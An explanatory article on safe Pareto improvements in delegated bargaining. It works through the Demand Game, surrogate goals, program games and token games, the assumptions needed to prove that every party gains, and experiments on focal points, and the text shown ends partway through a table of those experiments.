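# Hidden assumptions behind safe Pareto improvements in AI bargaining

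## What is a safe Pareto improvement?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way parties play a bargaining game that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been, however the game would otherwise have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term for situations in which parties hand a decision to representatives, human or artificial, and cannot tell how the representatives will settle it. The usual aim is to make a breakdown in bargaining less damaging, for example by replacing a war with something harmless, while each side keeps the same chances of getting its way.

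### Games with rival equilibria

Game theory describes a strategic situation by its players, the actions available to each player, and the payoffs. Each combination of the players' actions is an outcome, and each player has a payoff for every outcome, which is a number representing how much they value it. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

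The standard example of a bargaining problem is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can Dare or Swerve. The version below, from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), gives the column player an extra action, Concede.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

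An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever the other players do. Concede is strictly dominated because it always gives the column player 0, while Swerve gives 1 or 3. Game theorists normally assume that nobody plays such an action, and removing the third column leaves ordinary Chicken.

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes no player worse off, and a strict one if it also makes somebody better off. Both drivers swerving (3, 3) is a strict Pareto improvement on a crash (−9, −9). Neither (5, 1) nor (1, 5) is a Pareto improvement on the other, because moving between them lowers one player's payoff by 4.

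A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria without randomising: the row player dares and the column player swerves, or the reverse. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other. Deciding which to play is the problem of equilibrium selection. Two perfectly competent drivers can each dare, aiming for the equilibrium they prefer, and crash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) calls the problem unsolved and arguably unsolvable. People often avoid it by following conventions, such as keeping to the right. But as Oesterheld pointed out in a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, it is harder to guess what AI systems will do if they meet for the first time without having learned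 to play against each other.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a dispute between two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have just found oil in the desert between them. Each country can send its army to claim the desert (Demand with Military, DM), or raise an army but keep it at home for defence (Refrain with Military, RM). It can also go without an army, and either send its leader to claim the desert (Demand with Leader, DL) or make no claim (Refrain with Leader, RL). Aliceland picks the row.

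| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both actions with an army strictly dominate both actions without one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which have the same structure as Chicken. If one country demands and the other refrains, the first gets 2 and the second 0. If both demand, they fight a devastating war.

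Each parliament delegates the choice to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Alice leads one commission and Bob leads the other. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country, and these instructions are public and binding. Even if Alice and Bob are brilliant strategists, they may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, in which case there is a war.

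Now suppose each parliament instead tells its commission to choose only between DL and RL, so that no army is involved, and to dislike a clash of leaders exactly as much as it would have disliked a war. (A parliament could do this by paying its commission according to the fourth column of the table below.) The table pairs each possible outcome of the original game with its counterpart in the changed game.

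| Original outcome | What the countries get | Counterpart | Payoffs the commissions go by | What the countries get now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For the commissions, only the names of the actions have changed. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and, for each player, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. The changed game is isomorphic to the part of the original game that the commissions would have played, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that we should expect the commissions to settle it in the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now send two leaders who clash, and each country's payoff is 4 higher. In the other three cases nothing changes.

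The odd instruction to treat a quarrel between leaders as a war is essential. Suppose the parliaments only banned armies and let the commissions value everything at its true worth. Each country would then do better by sending its leader than by staying at home, whatever the other side did (1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1), so both would send their leaders and each would get 1. That is better than war, but a country that would have won the desert outright, and got 2, would be worse off under the deal and have good reason to refuse it.

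### The definition

Write Γ for the original game and u for the parties' own payoffs. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play Γ. The parties do not know what it will be, so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable. A changed game Γˢ gives the representatives some or all of the original actions and any payoffs the parties care to assign. Their Definition 1 then says that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

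u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, there is some player i for whom uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) > uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with positive probability.

Both sides of the inequality use u, the parties' real payoffs. The commissions' feelings about the result do not count, though Alice and Bob may feel they have failed badly after a clash of leaders. The definition compares what would happen in one game with what would happen in the other. It does not require every outcome of the changed game to beat every outcome of the original. The Demand Game could never meet that requirement, because Bobbesia gets 0 in the changed game if only Aliceland sends its leader, but 2 in the original if only Bobbesia sends its army. The claim that a change is a safe Pareto improvement therefore depends on a statement of how the outcomes of the two games match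 up, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a much simpler SPI. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting strictly dominates, but each player gets 2 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. Everyone can predict that the representatives will both defect by default, so telling both to cooperate is an SPI. The theory matters for games like Chicken, where nobody can predict the default.

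### Why the parties want to avoid probabilities

If the parties could assign an expected payoff to the original game, they would have little need for an SPI. In the Demand Game's only symmetric equilibrium, for example, each commission sends the army with probability 1/4. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. An ordinary treaty under which both arm and both stay at home gives each country 1, so both should sign it.

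The 0.75 is hard to obtain. The parties delegated because they could not work out the game for themselves, and there is no agreed procedure for choosing among equilibria. They may have no basis for any probabilities, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. If they do have beliefs, these may conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a proposal to settle Chicken by tossing a coin over who swerves. With the payoffs in the table above, the toss is worth 3 to each driver. If each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5, and both reject the toss. They cannot both be right, but no deal based on their expectations can satisfy them both. Asking them what they expect does not help much either, because a driver who claims to be certain of winning is in a better position to demand a large share, whatever he privately believes.

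An SPI avoids this argument. Aliceland and Bobbesia can each be sure of winning the desert and still both accept the changed game, because each expects to win that one too. A party with no beliefs at all can also accept it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reason that such a party considers every model it can think of for how the representatives behave, and finds that the changed game is at least as good under all of them and better under some.

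A Pareto improvement is "safe" if one can be sure of it without knowing how the original game would have gone. In the interview with AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of paying the other side $10 not to play the game as an unsafe Pareto improvement. The payment might well leave both sides better off, but one would have to know how the game would have gone to be sure.

### Surrogate goals

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions, but a surrogate goal needs only one party to act. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that other people's threats target that goal instead of anything the principal cares about. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Bob has handed some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements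 attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The agent might give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

Suppose instead that Bob has told his agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. She is no worse off, because carrying out the threat costs her the same and the agent is as likely to give in as before. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob isn't harmed.

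Alice is now indifferent between the two threats, so she may still choose the one against Bob's real interests. Bob can deal with this by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to that threat. He also has to convince Alice that the agent really has the new goal, since otherwise she has no reason to threaten it.

Bob has other ways of dealing with threats, but they bring back the original problem. He could vow never to give in, but that would make Alice worse off, and she might already have vowed to ignore any such vow. He could pay her to go away, but then they would have to bargain over the price.

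### Conditional commitments and program games

In the Demand Game, neither country should adopt the new instructions unless the other does. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could send in its own and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each country therefore needs a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose content depends on the other side's policy. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example of the simplest kind, in which an agent commits to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if its counterpart has committed to the same strategy.

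Program games make this precise. Each player submits a computer program that takes the other players' programs as input and returns an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Neither gains by submitting something else, since the other program would then defect. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an instruction that lets the representative play a given game as it sees fit. Each country can then submit a program that has its commission play the changed game if the other program is identical, and sends the army otherwise. A country that submits anything else faces an army and gets at most 0. Every outcome of the changed game gives each country at least 0, so neither has a reason to deviate.

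Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can come about in this way, provided that default play gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. But program games have many equilibria, so the result shows only that the parties could end up at an SPI, not that they will.

The program setting also led to a broader definition, in which an SPI is any transformation of the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off, whichever programs they started with (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, 2024). The paper's main construction is renegotiation, in which the programs bargain as they would have done anyway and, if the result is wasteful for both sides, replace it with a better one. DiGiovanni's agenda describes a version in which two sides whose talks have failed simulate a war and abide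 by the result.

Safe Pareto improvements are possible even without representatives. In a token game, the players first commit to turning each outcome into specific real actions or payments, then write down symbolic moves. For the Chicken table above, Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a token game in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2 instead of −9, a winner still gets 5, a loser gets 3 instead of 1, and two drivers who both swerve get 4 each. To produce (5, 3), for instance, the players commit to playing Dare and Concede, which yields (8, 0), and to having the winner transfer 3 to the loser. The two games are isomorphic, so the drivers have the same reason to dare as before.

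### Why AI agents make the idea relevant

The definition is not specific to AI. Oesterheld grants in the AXRP interview that human organisations are partly transparent in the way that program games require, since they have written rules and members one can question. But a person can't easily choose to start caring about burnt money, and proving that to somebody else is even harder. The first kind of SPI, in which representatives pursue altered payoffs, requires a clear view of how they make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this seems unattainable when the people with a stake in the result make the decisions in their own heads. A developer, by contrast, can choose an AI agent's goals and might be able to show the agent's code to the other side.

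There is some early evidence on the first half of that. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned, and tested them on 101 scenarios. Two methods produced the closest match between responses to ordinary threats and responses to surrogate threats. One was fine-tuning (further training on examples), which they did with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The other was a procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and answers that threat in a fresh context. Both did far better than explaining the goal in a prompt. So a developer can install something close to a surrogate goal in a language model. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe that the goal was there.

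Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that when AI systems can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments also become more credible, and so more attractive. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. By the time they can, they are already committed to a conflict. SPIs are meant for agents like these, which can easily make binding commitments and may make bad ones.

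### Origins

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published it in 2017 in the post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, an agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, in the hope that people who would have threatened its life will threaten to make the sphere instead.

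Baumann already wanted the change to leave threats about as attractive as before, because threateners might have reason to punish a change that hurt them. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea but argued that it undermines itself, because an agent that now truly cares about spheres has the same reason to protect them with yet another goal. Baumann answered that the agent could commit to keeping the new goal, though he admitted that it was unclear how.

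Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to SPIs in a conference paper of 2021 and a longer journal article of 2022.

### What "safe" leaves open

An SPI is safe only against uncertainty about which equilibrium the representatives would have reached, and only under certain assumptions. The proof for the Demand Game assumes that representatives never choose strictly dominated actions and that they settle isomorphic games in the same way. The parties must also know the payoffs well enough to build the changed game, and be able to verify each other's instructions. They need a definite default to compare the result with, and the payoffs must cover everyone whose welfare is supposed to count. The commissions must demand no more than they would have if no SPI had been available, which is open to doubt once everybody knows that a clash will be harmless. Each party must also want to take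 part, and must agree to the same SPI as its counterpart even when a different one would suit it better.

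## What must be assumed to prove that every party gains?

Part of the proof that a changed game is safe is pure logic and holds however the representatives behave. The rest depends on two assumptions about how they play. Oesterheld and Conitzer keep these parts separate, so readers can see what each assumption contributes.

### Outcome correspondence

An outcome correspondence is a claim about how play in one game relates to play in another. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome of a game Γ a set of outcomes of a second game Γ′. As before, Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ. Then Γ ∼Φ Γ′ means that

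Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the representatives would reach outcome a in Γ, then in Γ′ they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a). The prediction is exact if Φ(a) has one member and trivially true if it contains every outcome of Γ′. An empty Φ(a) expresses the belief that the representatives never reach a in Γ.

Correspondences are transitive, so one can compare two games that look quite different by way of a third. If Γ ∼Φ Γ′ and Γ′ ∼Ψ Γ″, then the outcome of Γ′ lies in Φ(Π(Γ)), and the outcome of Γ″ lies in the set Ψ assigns to the outcome of Γ′. So the outcome of Γ″ lies in Ψ(Φ(Π(Γ))).

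An outcome correspondence Φ from Γ to Γˢ is Pareto-improving if, for every outcome a of Γ, every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every party, judged by the parties' own payoffs. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3, a changed game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if such a correspondence exists.

To prove this, first suppose there is such a correspondence. Whatever happens in Γ, the outcome of Γˢ is in the corresponding set, and everything in that set is at least as good for everyone as the outcome of Γ, so Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose Γˢ is an SPI. Let Φ assign to each outcome a of Γ all the outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good as a for everyone. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction, and the correspondence holds because an SPI always leads to one of those outcomes.

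The theorem assumes nothing about the representatives, so it can't show by itself that any particular change is safe. It also doesn't show that anyone gains. In the Demand Game, for example, the SPI is strict only if war is possible.

### The two assumptions

**Assumption 1.** Representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action does not affect how they play the rest of the game.

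As a correspondence, this maps every outcome that involves the dominated action to the empty set and every other outcome to itself. The second part is an additional requirement, with which Assumption 1 rules out any representative that never chooses a dominated action but is still influenced by its presence, for example because it favours whichever action dominates the most others.

Removing one action can make another dominated, and transitivity lets us keep removing dominated actions until none are left. The game is then fully reduced, and the order of removal makes no difference.

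**Assumption 2.** If two fully reduced games are isomorphic, there is an isomorphism Φ between them such that Γ ∼Φ Γ′.

Under Assumption 2, if the representatives would reach some outcome in one game, they would reach its renamed counterpart in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe both assumptions as fairly weak. Game theorists have long removed strictly dominated actions, and no Nash equilibrium uses an action eliminated this way. Assumption 2 is more open to dispute, since the names of actions and the context can influence which equilibrium people choose.

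Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that these assumptions support only two kinds of SPI. In a simple SPI, every outcome of the reduced changed game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the reduced original. In an isomorphism SPI, the two reduced games are isomorphic, and each outcome of the changed game is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the original. Simple SPIs, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, need only Assumption 1.

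### Chicken with Concede

The version of Chicken in which the column driver can also Concede illustrates how the steps combine. The table shows Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game, which turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, and the real actions and payments that produce the new payoffs.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the drivers are bound to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 |
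| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes (8, 0), row pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes (8, 0), row pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes (8, 0), row pays 4 |

The extra value comes from Concede, which gives the drivers a total payoff of 8, compared with at most 6 in the rest of the game.

The proof that the token game is an SPI starts with Assumption 1. Swerve strictly dominates Concede, so the representatives play Chicken with Concede as they would play ordinary Chicken. Ordinary Chicken is isomorphic to the token game, so by Assumption 2 their outcomes correspond row by row as in the table. By transitivity, the outcomes of Chicken with Concede correspond to those of the token game in the same way. The new payoff 0.5v + 2.5 is at least v whenever v is at most 5, and nobody gets more than 5 in ordinary Chicken, so no party does worse.

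The lottery keeps the risk of a real crash because promising to swerve instead would fail for the same reason as merely banning armies in the Demand Game. If two Dares gave each driver 3, neither would have a reason to swerve, and a driver who would have won 5 would probably end up with 3.

The −2 is only an expected payoff. The drivers still crash with probability 5/12 and get −9, which is no worse than the crash they would have had anyway. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also studied token games in which each token outcome stands for one definite outcome of the original game. These games guarantee the exact payoffs but allow fewer improvements.

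Such promises are fairly easy to enforce. The drivers can write down their token moves in private, reveal them together, and use a public source of randomness for the lottery. Anyone can then check whether they did what the result required, without inspecting how they decided, so a court or the drivers' concern for their reputations could hold them to their promises.

Using payments also assumes that the drivers can transfer any amount of utility without loss. If a tenth of every payment disappeared, a column driver who won would receive 4.5 instead of 5, so the token game would no longer be safe. A less ambitious token game that turned v into 0.7v + 1.5 would still work if the drivers threw away a small surplus.

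Assumption 2 is necessary in this example because a simple SPI would have to give each driver at least 5 whatever happened, and they have only 8 to share.

### Can both assumptions hold?

Under Assumption 2, play respects at least one isomorphism between the two games. Play cannot be required to respect all of them. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself with Rock renamed as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock. If play had to respect that renaming, representatives who play Rock would have to play Paper in the same game.

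A similar problem explains why the assumption applies only to fully reduced games. For example, two copies of Rock–Paper–Scissors might each include an extra, strictly dominated action. In one copy, a player can resign and pay the opponent $10 if the opponent plays Rock. In the other, the payment is due if the opponent plays Paper. The only isomorphism between these games maps Rock to Paper. But under Assumption 1, nobody resigns and the option to do so makes no difference, so that option shouldn't determine how the two games match up.

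A party doesn't need to know which isomorphism the representatives will respect, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that all isomorphisms between two games have the same effect on payoffs. Each must map a player's highest payoff to that player's highest payoff in the other game, and likewise for the lowest, and two points determine a straight line. In Chicken, 5 must map to 5 and −9 to −2, so a payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

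To show that the assumptions don't contradict each other, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book. Every page describes a fully reduced game and recommends an action. Each fully reduced game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. When a representative faces a game, it removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page, translates the names of the actions and does what the book recommends. If several translations are possible, all representatives use the same rule to choose among them.

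Removing a dominated action from the game doesn't change the page, so Assumption 1 holds. Isomorphic games lead to the same page, so Assumption 2 holds too. The representatives can fail to coordinate because they can own different books. If both books recommend daring, the representatives crash in Chicken and both dare in the token game. Such representatives are therefore possible, but the argument doesn't show whether a real commission or AI agent resembles one.

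The following game shows why Assumption 1 can't simply be extended to weak dominance, where one action never does worse than another and sometimes does better.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If you remove Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for the column player, so you then remove Left. If you remove Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, so you then remove Right. A version of Assumption 1 for weak dominance would therefore imply that the column player never plays either Left or Right.

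Other assumptions can be added without contradiction, and in some games an SPI can't be proved without them. Suppose Aliceland in the Demand Game had two ways to invade, both with the same payoffs against an armed Bobbesia. It would then have three sensible actions with an army and only two without one, so the parliaments could not construct an isomorphic game without armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer can recover the SPI only by also assuming that duplicate actions can be merged.

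One can also remove actions that are strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, the share that had an SPI through a token game without payments rose from 9.0% to 13.5%. A stronger assumption about the representatives usually makes more improvements provable, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

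### Where Assumption 1 fails

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that Assumption 1 is implausible for most games if the representatives can make credible commitments of their own, delegate to further representatives, or play the game repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, agents may well cooperate if they can make conditional commitments or expect to play each other again.

This is awkward for AI bargaining because the parties need strong powers of commitment to set up an SPI, but their representatives must have none once play begins. An AI agent that can bind itself, or bind a successor and hand it the decision, fails the second condition unless someone removes that ability.

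In Chicken with Concede, the row driver can lose from adopting the token game, because the row driver gets 8 if the column driver concedes but never more than 5 in the token game. If the representatives can make binding deals with payments, they can also see that Concede produces the largest total. If the column driver would otherwise have swerved and got 1, the row driver's representative might offer 2 in return for conceding. The result is (6, 2), which both prefer to (5, 1). The row driver would then get 6 by default, and so would lose 1 if the drivers adopted the token game and it ended at (5, 3).

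Repetition can have the same effect without payments. Suppose the column driver concedes in two rounds out of three, and in the third it dares while the row driver swerves. The row driver gets 8, 8 and 1, an average of about 5.7 a round, and the column driver gets 0, 0 and 5, an average of about 1.7. Both do better than if the row driver won 5 to 1 every time. If the column driver stops conceding, the row driver can dare in every round from then on and hold it to 1 a round. A patient column driver therefore has good reason to keep choosing an action strictly dominated in any single round.

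If the drivers can't rule out Concede, one option is to keep it in the game and look for a token game isomorphic to the whole table. This requires Assumption 2 to hold for games that are not fully reduced. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem on payments determines when this is possible. No outcome has a higher total than (8, 0), so neither driver can get more there unless the other gets less, and a safe change must leave both of those payoffs unchanged. 8 is the row driver's highest payoff, so the lower ones can still rise towards it. The column driver's 0 lies between −9 and 5. Any linear rescaling that keeps 0 fixed and raises the payoffs on one side of it lowers those on the other, so the column driver's payoffs can't change.

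The best available token game moves each of the row driver's payoffs 2/7 of the way towards 8.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | If Concede is ruled out | If Concede is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −4.1, −9 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 5.9, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4.4, 3 |
| Column concedes | 8, 0 | – | 8, 0 |

So an SPI still exists, but the row driver receives all of the gain, and a crash is still just as bad for the column driver. One-sided results like this are common. Payments made a token SPI possible in 46% of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, but in 71% of those games only one player could gain.

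Deleting Concede is even worse, because it leaves ordinary Chicken, where every outcome except the crash has a total of 6, the maximum, and no token game with payments is an SPI (though the drivers could still gain by selling an outsider a claim on the result). The original token game works because the drivers can promise to play Concede, which their representatives would never choose for themselves.

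### Other assumptions about play

Theorem 3 does not require these particular assumptions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) allows any assumptions that can be written as outcome correspondences. In the paper, someone must choose which of several games other people will play, and has a possibly incomplete ranking of the outcomes.

Each game is treated as a variable whose possible values are its outcomes, and each assumption specifies which pairs of outcomes two games can have together. Computer scientists call this a binary constraint structure. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every assignment of outcomes to games that satisfies all the assumptions. It is a safe Pareto improvement if its outcome is at least as good for every player in every such assignment.

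One could assume, for instance, that the players always reach a Nash equilibrium without randomising. In Chicken this would rule out both the crash and the double swerve, so the token game's only benefit would be the loser's extra 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the assumption questionable when a game has several equilibria. It also assumes away much of the problem SPIs are meant to solve.

They also propose an assumption for games that are similar but not isomorphic. In the game on the left below, both players do best if both choose High, but Low is the cautious choice. In the game on the right, the payoffs differ from those on the left only in ways that favour High.

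| | High | Low | | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 | | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

It seems reasonable to assume that a player who would choose High on the left would also choose it on the right, while a player who would choose Low on the left might choose either. This assumption is weaker than what an isomorphism provides, and here it isn't enough to prove that both players gain. Two players who would have got 7 each by choosing Low on the left could make different choices on the right and end up with 1 and 3.

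The more assumptions there are, the harder it is to work out what they jointly imply. Correspondences can be intersected as well as chained. If two correspondences between the same games both hold, the outcome must lie in both sets. Oesterheld and Conitzer had left this rule out of their earlier paper. Even with it, step-by-step inference can miss some implications. Suppose four variables can each take three values, and every two of them must differ. This is impossible, but the rules don't detect it because each step involves at most three variables, and any three can all differ.

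For arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so probably no efficient method always works. But the rules find every safe improvement that follows from Assumptions 1 and 2, even with the added assumptions about Nash equilibria and about games like the pair above. If the rules find none, anyone who still claims a change is safe must be assuming something more about how the representatives play.

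## Will the changed game be settled the same way as the original?

The parties to a safe Pareto improvement need to believe that whatever leads their representatives to an outcome in the original game would lead them to the matching outcome in the changed game. This belief rests on Assumption 2, that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. The parties don't need to know which equilibrium their representatives would choose.

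If the belief is wrong, the drivers in Chicken with Concede can lose by adopting the token game. Suppose the original game would have ended at (5, 1), with the row driver daring and the column driver swerving, but the token game ends the other way round, at (3, 5), so the row driver loses 2. Or suppose both would have swerved and got 3 each, but in the token game both dare and get −2, so each loses 5.

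| What would have happened | Token outcomes that hurt nobody | Token outcomes that hurt somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare (−9, −9) | All four | None |
| Both swerve (3, 3) | (4, 4), (5, 3), (3, 5) | (−2, −2) |
| Row wins (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (3, 5), (4, 4), (−2, −2) |
| Column wins (1, 5) | (3, 5) | (5, 3), (4, 4), (−2, −2) |

If the drivers would have crashed in the original game, any result of the token game is an improvement, but if one of them would have won, only the exact counterpart of that result is safe. Drivers who already have a good way of avoiding a crash, such as a rule about who gives way, therefore have the most to lose if it doesn't carry over to the token game.

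For parties who care only about expected payoffs, a weaker match is enough, in which each outcome is as likely in the token game as its counterpart is in the original. In Chicken's only equilibrium with randomising, each driver dares with probability 1/6. If the representatives played this equilibrium independently in the two games, the outcomes would match only 52% of the time. A driver could then lose a game he would have won, so the improvement would lack the certainty that the definition requires. But each driver's expected payoff would still rise from 2.67 to 3.83. More generally, no driver's expected payoff can fall as long as the probabilities are the same in both games, and the drivers don't need to know those probabilities.

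### Why names and scales might not matter

Oesterheld and Conitzer point to a precedent for Assumption 2. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory of equilibrium selection to give the same result when someone renames the actions or rescales the payoffs. Renaming actions doesn't change what anyone gets. Payoffs in game theory represent how a player ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes, and multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change those rankings.

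In Chicken, let p be the probability a driver assigns to the other driver daring. In the original game, daring is worth 5 − 14p and swerving is worth 3 − 2p. In the token game, daring is worth 5 − 7p and swerving is worth 4 − p. In both games, daring is better if p is below 1/6, so a driver with the same belief in both makes the same choice in both.

However, this doesn't explain where the belief comes from. A driver should dare if they think the other will dare with probability 10%, but swerve if they think the probability is 20%. Anything that makes the belief differ between the two games can change the result, even if it is unrelated to the payoffs.

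### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve such problems by using details that standard game theory leaves out. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts his example of two army commanders who must each decide where to halt. A river or a ridge may strike both as the obvious place, even if it leaves one side with more land. The commander who gets less land accepts it because each expects the other to stop there. Schelling called an equilibrium that players reach in this way a focal point. The detail that makes it stand out can be a label, a precedent or the identity of the players.

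A safe Pareto improvement can remove the cue that the players would have used to coordinate. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have long halted their armies at the same ridge, so their commissions would have divided the desert there without a war. If a contest between unarmed leaders replaces war, the commissions have no such history to guide them and might fail to agree.

Cues that depend on who is playing are more likely to carry over to the changed game, because the same representatives play both games. In Holm's experiments in Sweden, both men and women bargained more aggressively when they knew their opponent was a woman. A changed game would presumably preserve that effect.

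Some focal points depend on the payoffs, and rescaling can destroy these too. Two games can be isomorphic even if one multiplies each player's payoffs by a different number, so an equal division in one game can become unequal in the other. In the token game for drivers who can't rule out Concede, (3, 3) becomes (4.4, 3). Representatives who would both have swerved because the result was equal no longer have that reason.

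Experimental evidence suggests that people can settle isomorphic games differently. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf in which two players divided 100 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. Players who knew only their own prize often split the points 50:50. When they knew both prizes, they often chose a split that gave both the same expected winnings, such as 80 points for a player with a $5 prize and 20 for a player with a $20 prize. The games are isomorphic because raising one player's prize only multiplies that player's payoffs by a constant.

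### Experiments on labels

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how far labels help people coordinate. In one game, two players chose between options labelled X and Y, and each earned $5 only if their choices matched. 76% chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64% of the time. Without labels, players who chose at random would match half the time. A changed game that kept the payoffs but removed the labels could therefore produce more coordination failures than the original.

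Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper has a more cautious version of Assumption 2 that allows for this. X and Y have the same payoffs, so under this version a player who would choose X in one game might choose either option in the other. The assumption therefore doesn't predict that two players who agree in the first game will also agree in the second. The actions in Chicken aren't symmetric in this way, so even the cautious version makes an exact prediction there, and a mismatch would contradict it.

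Safe Pareto improvements are mainly for games in which the players want different equilibria, and labels were much less effective in those games. Crawford and colleagues changed the payoffs so that each option gave one player $5 and the other more, with each option favouring a different player.

| Larger payoff | Players who chose X | Chance that two players agree |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payoffs) | 76% | 64% |
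| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

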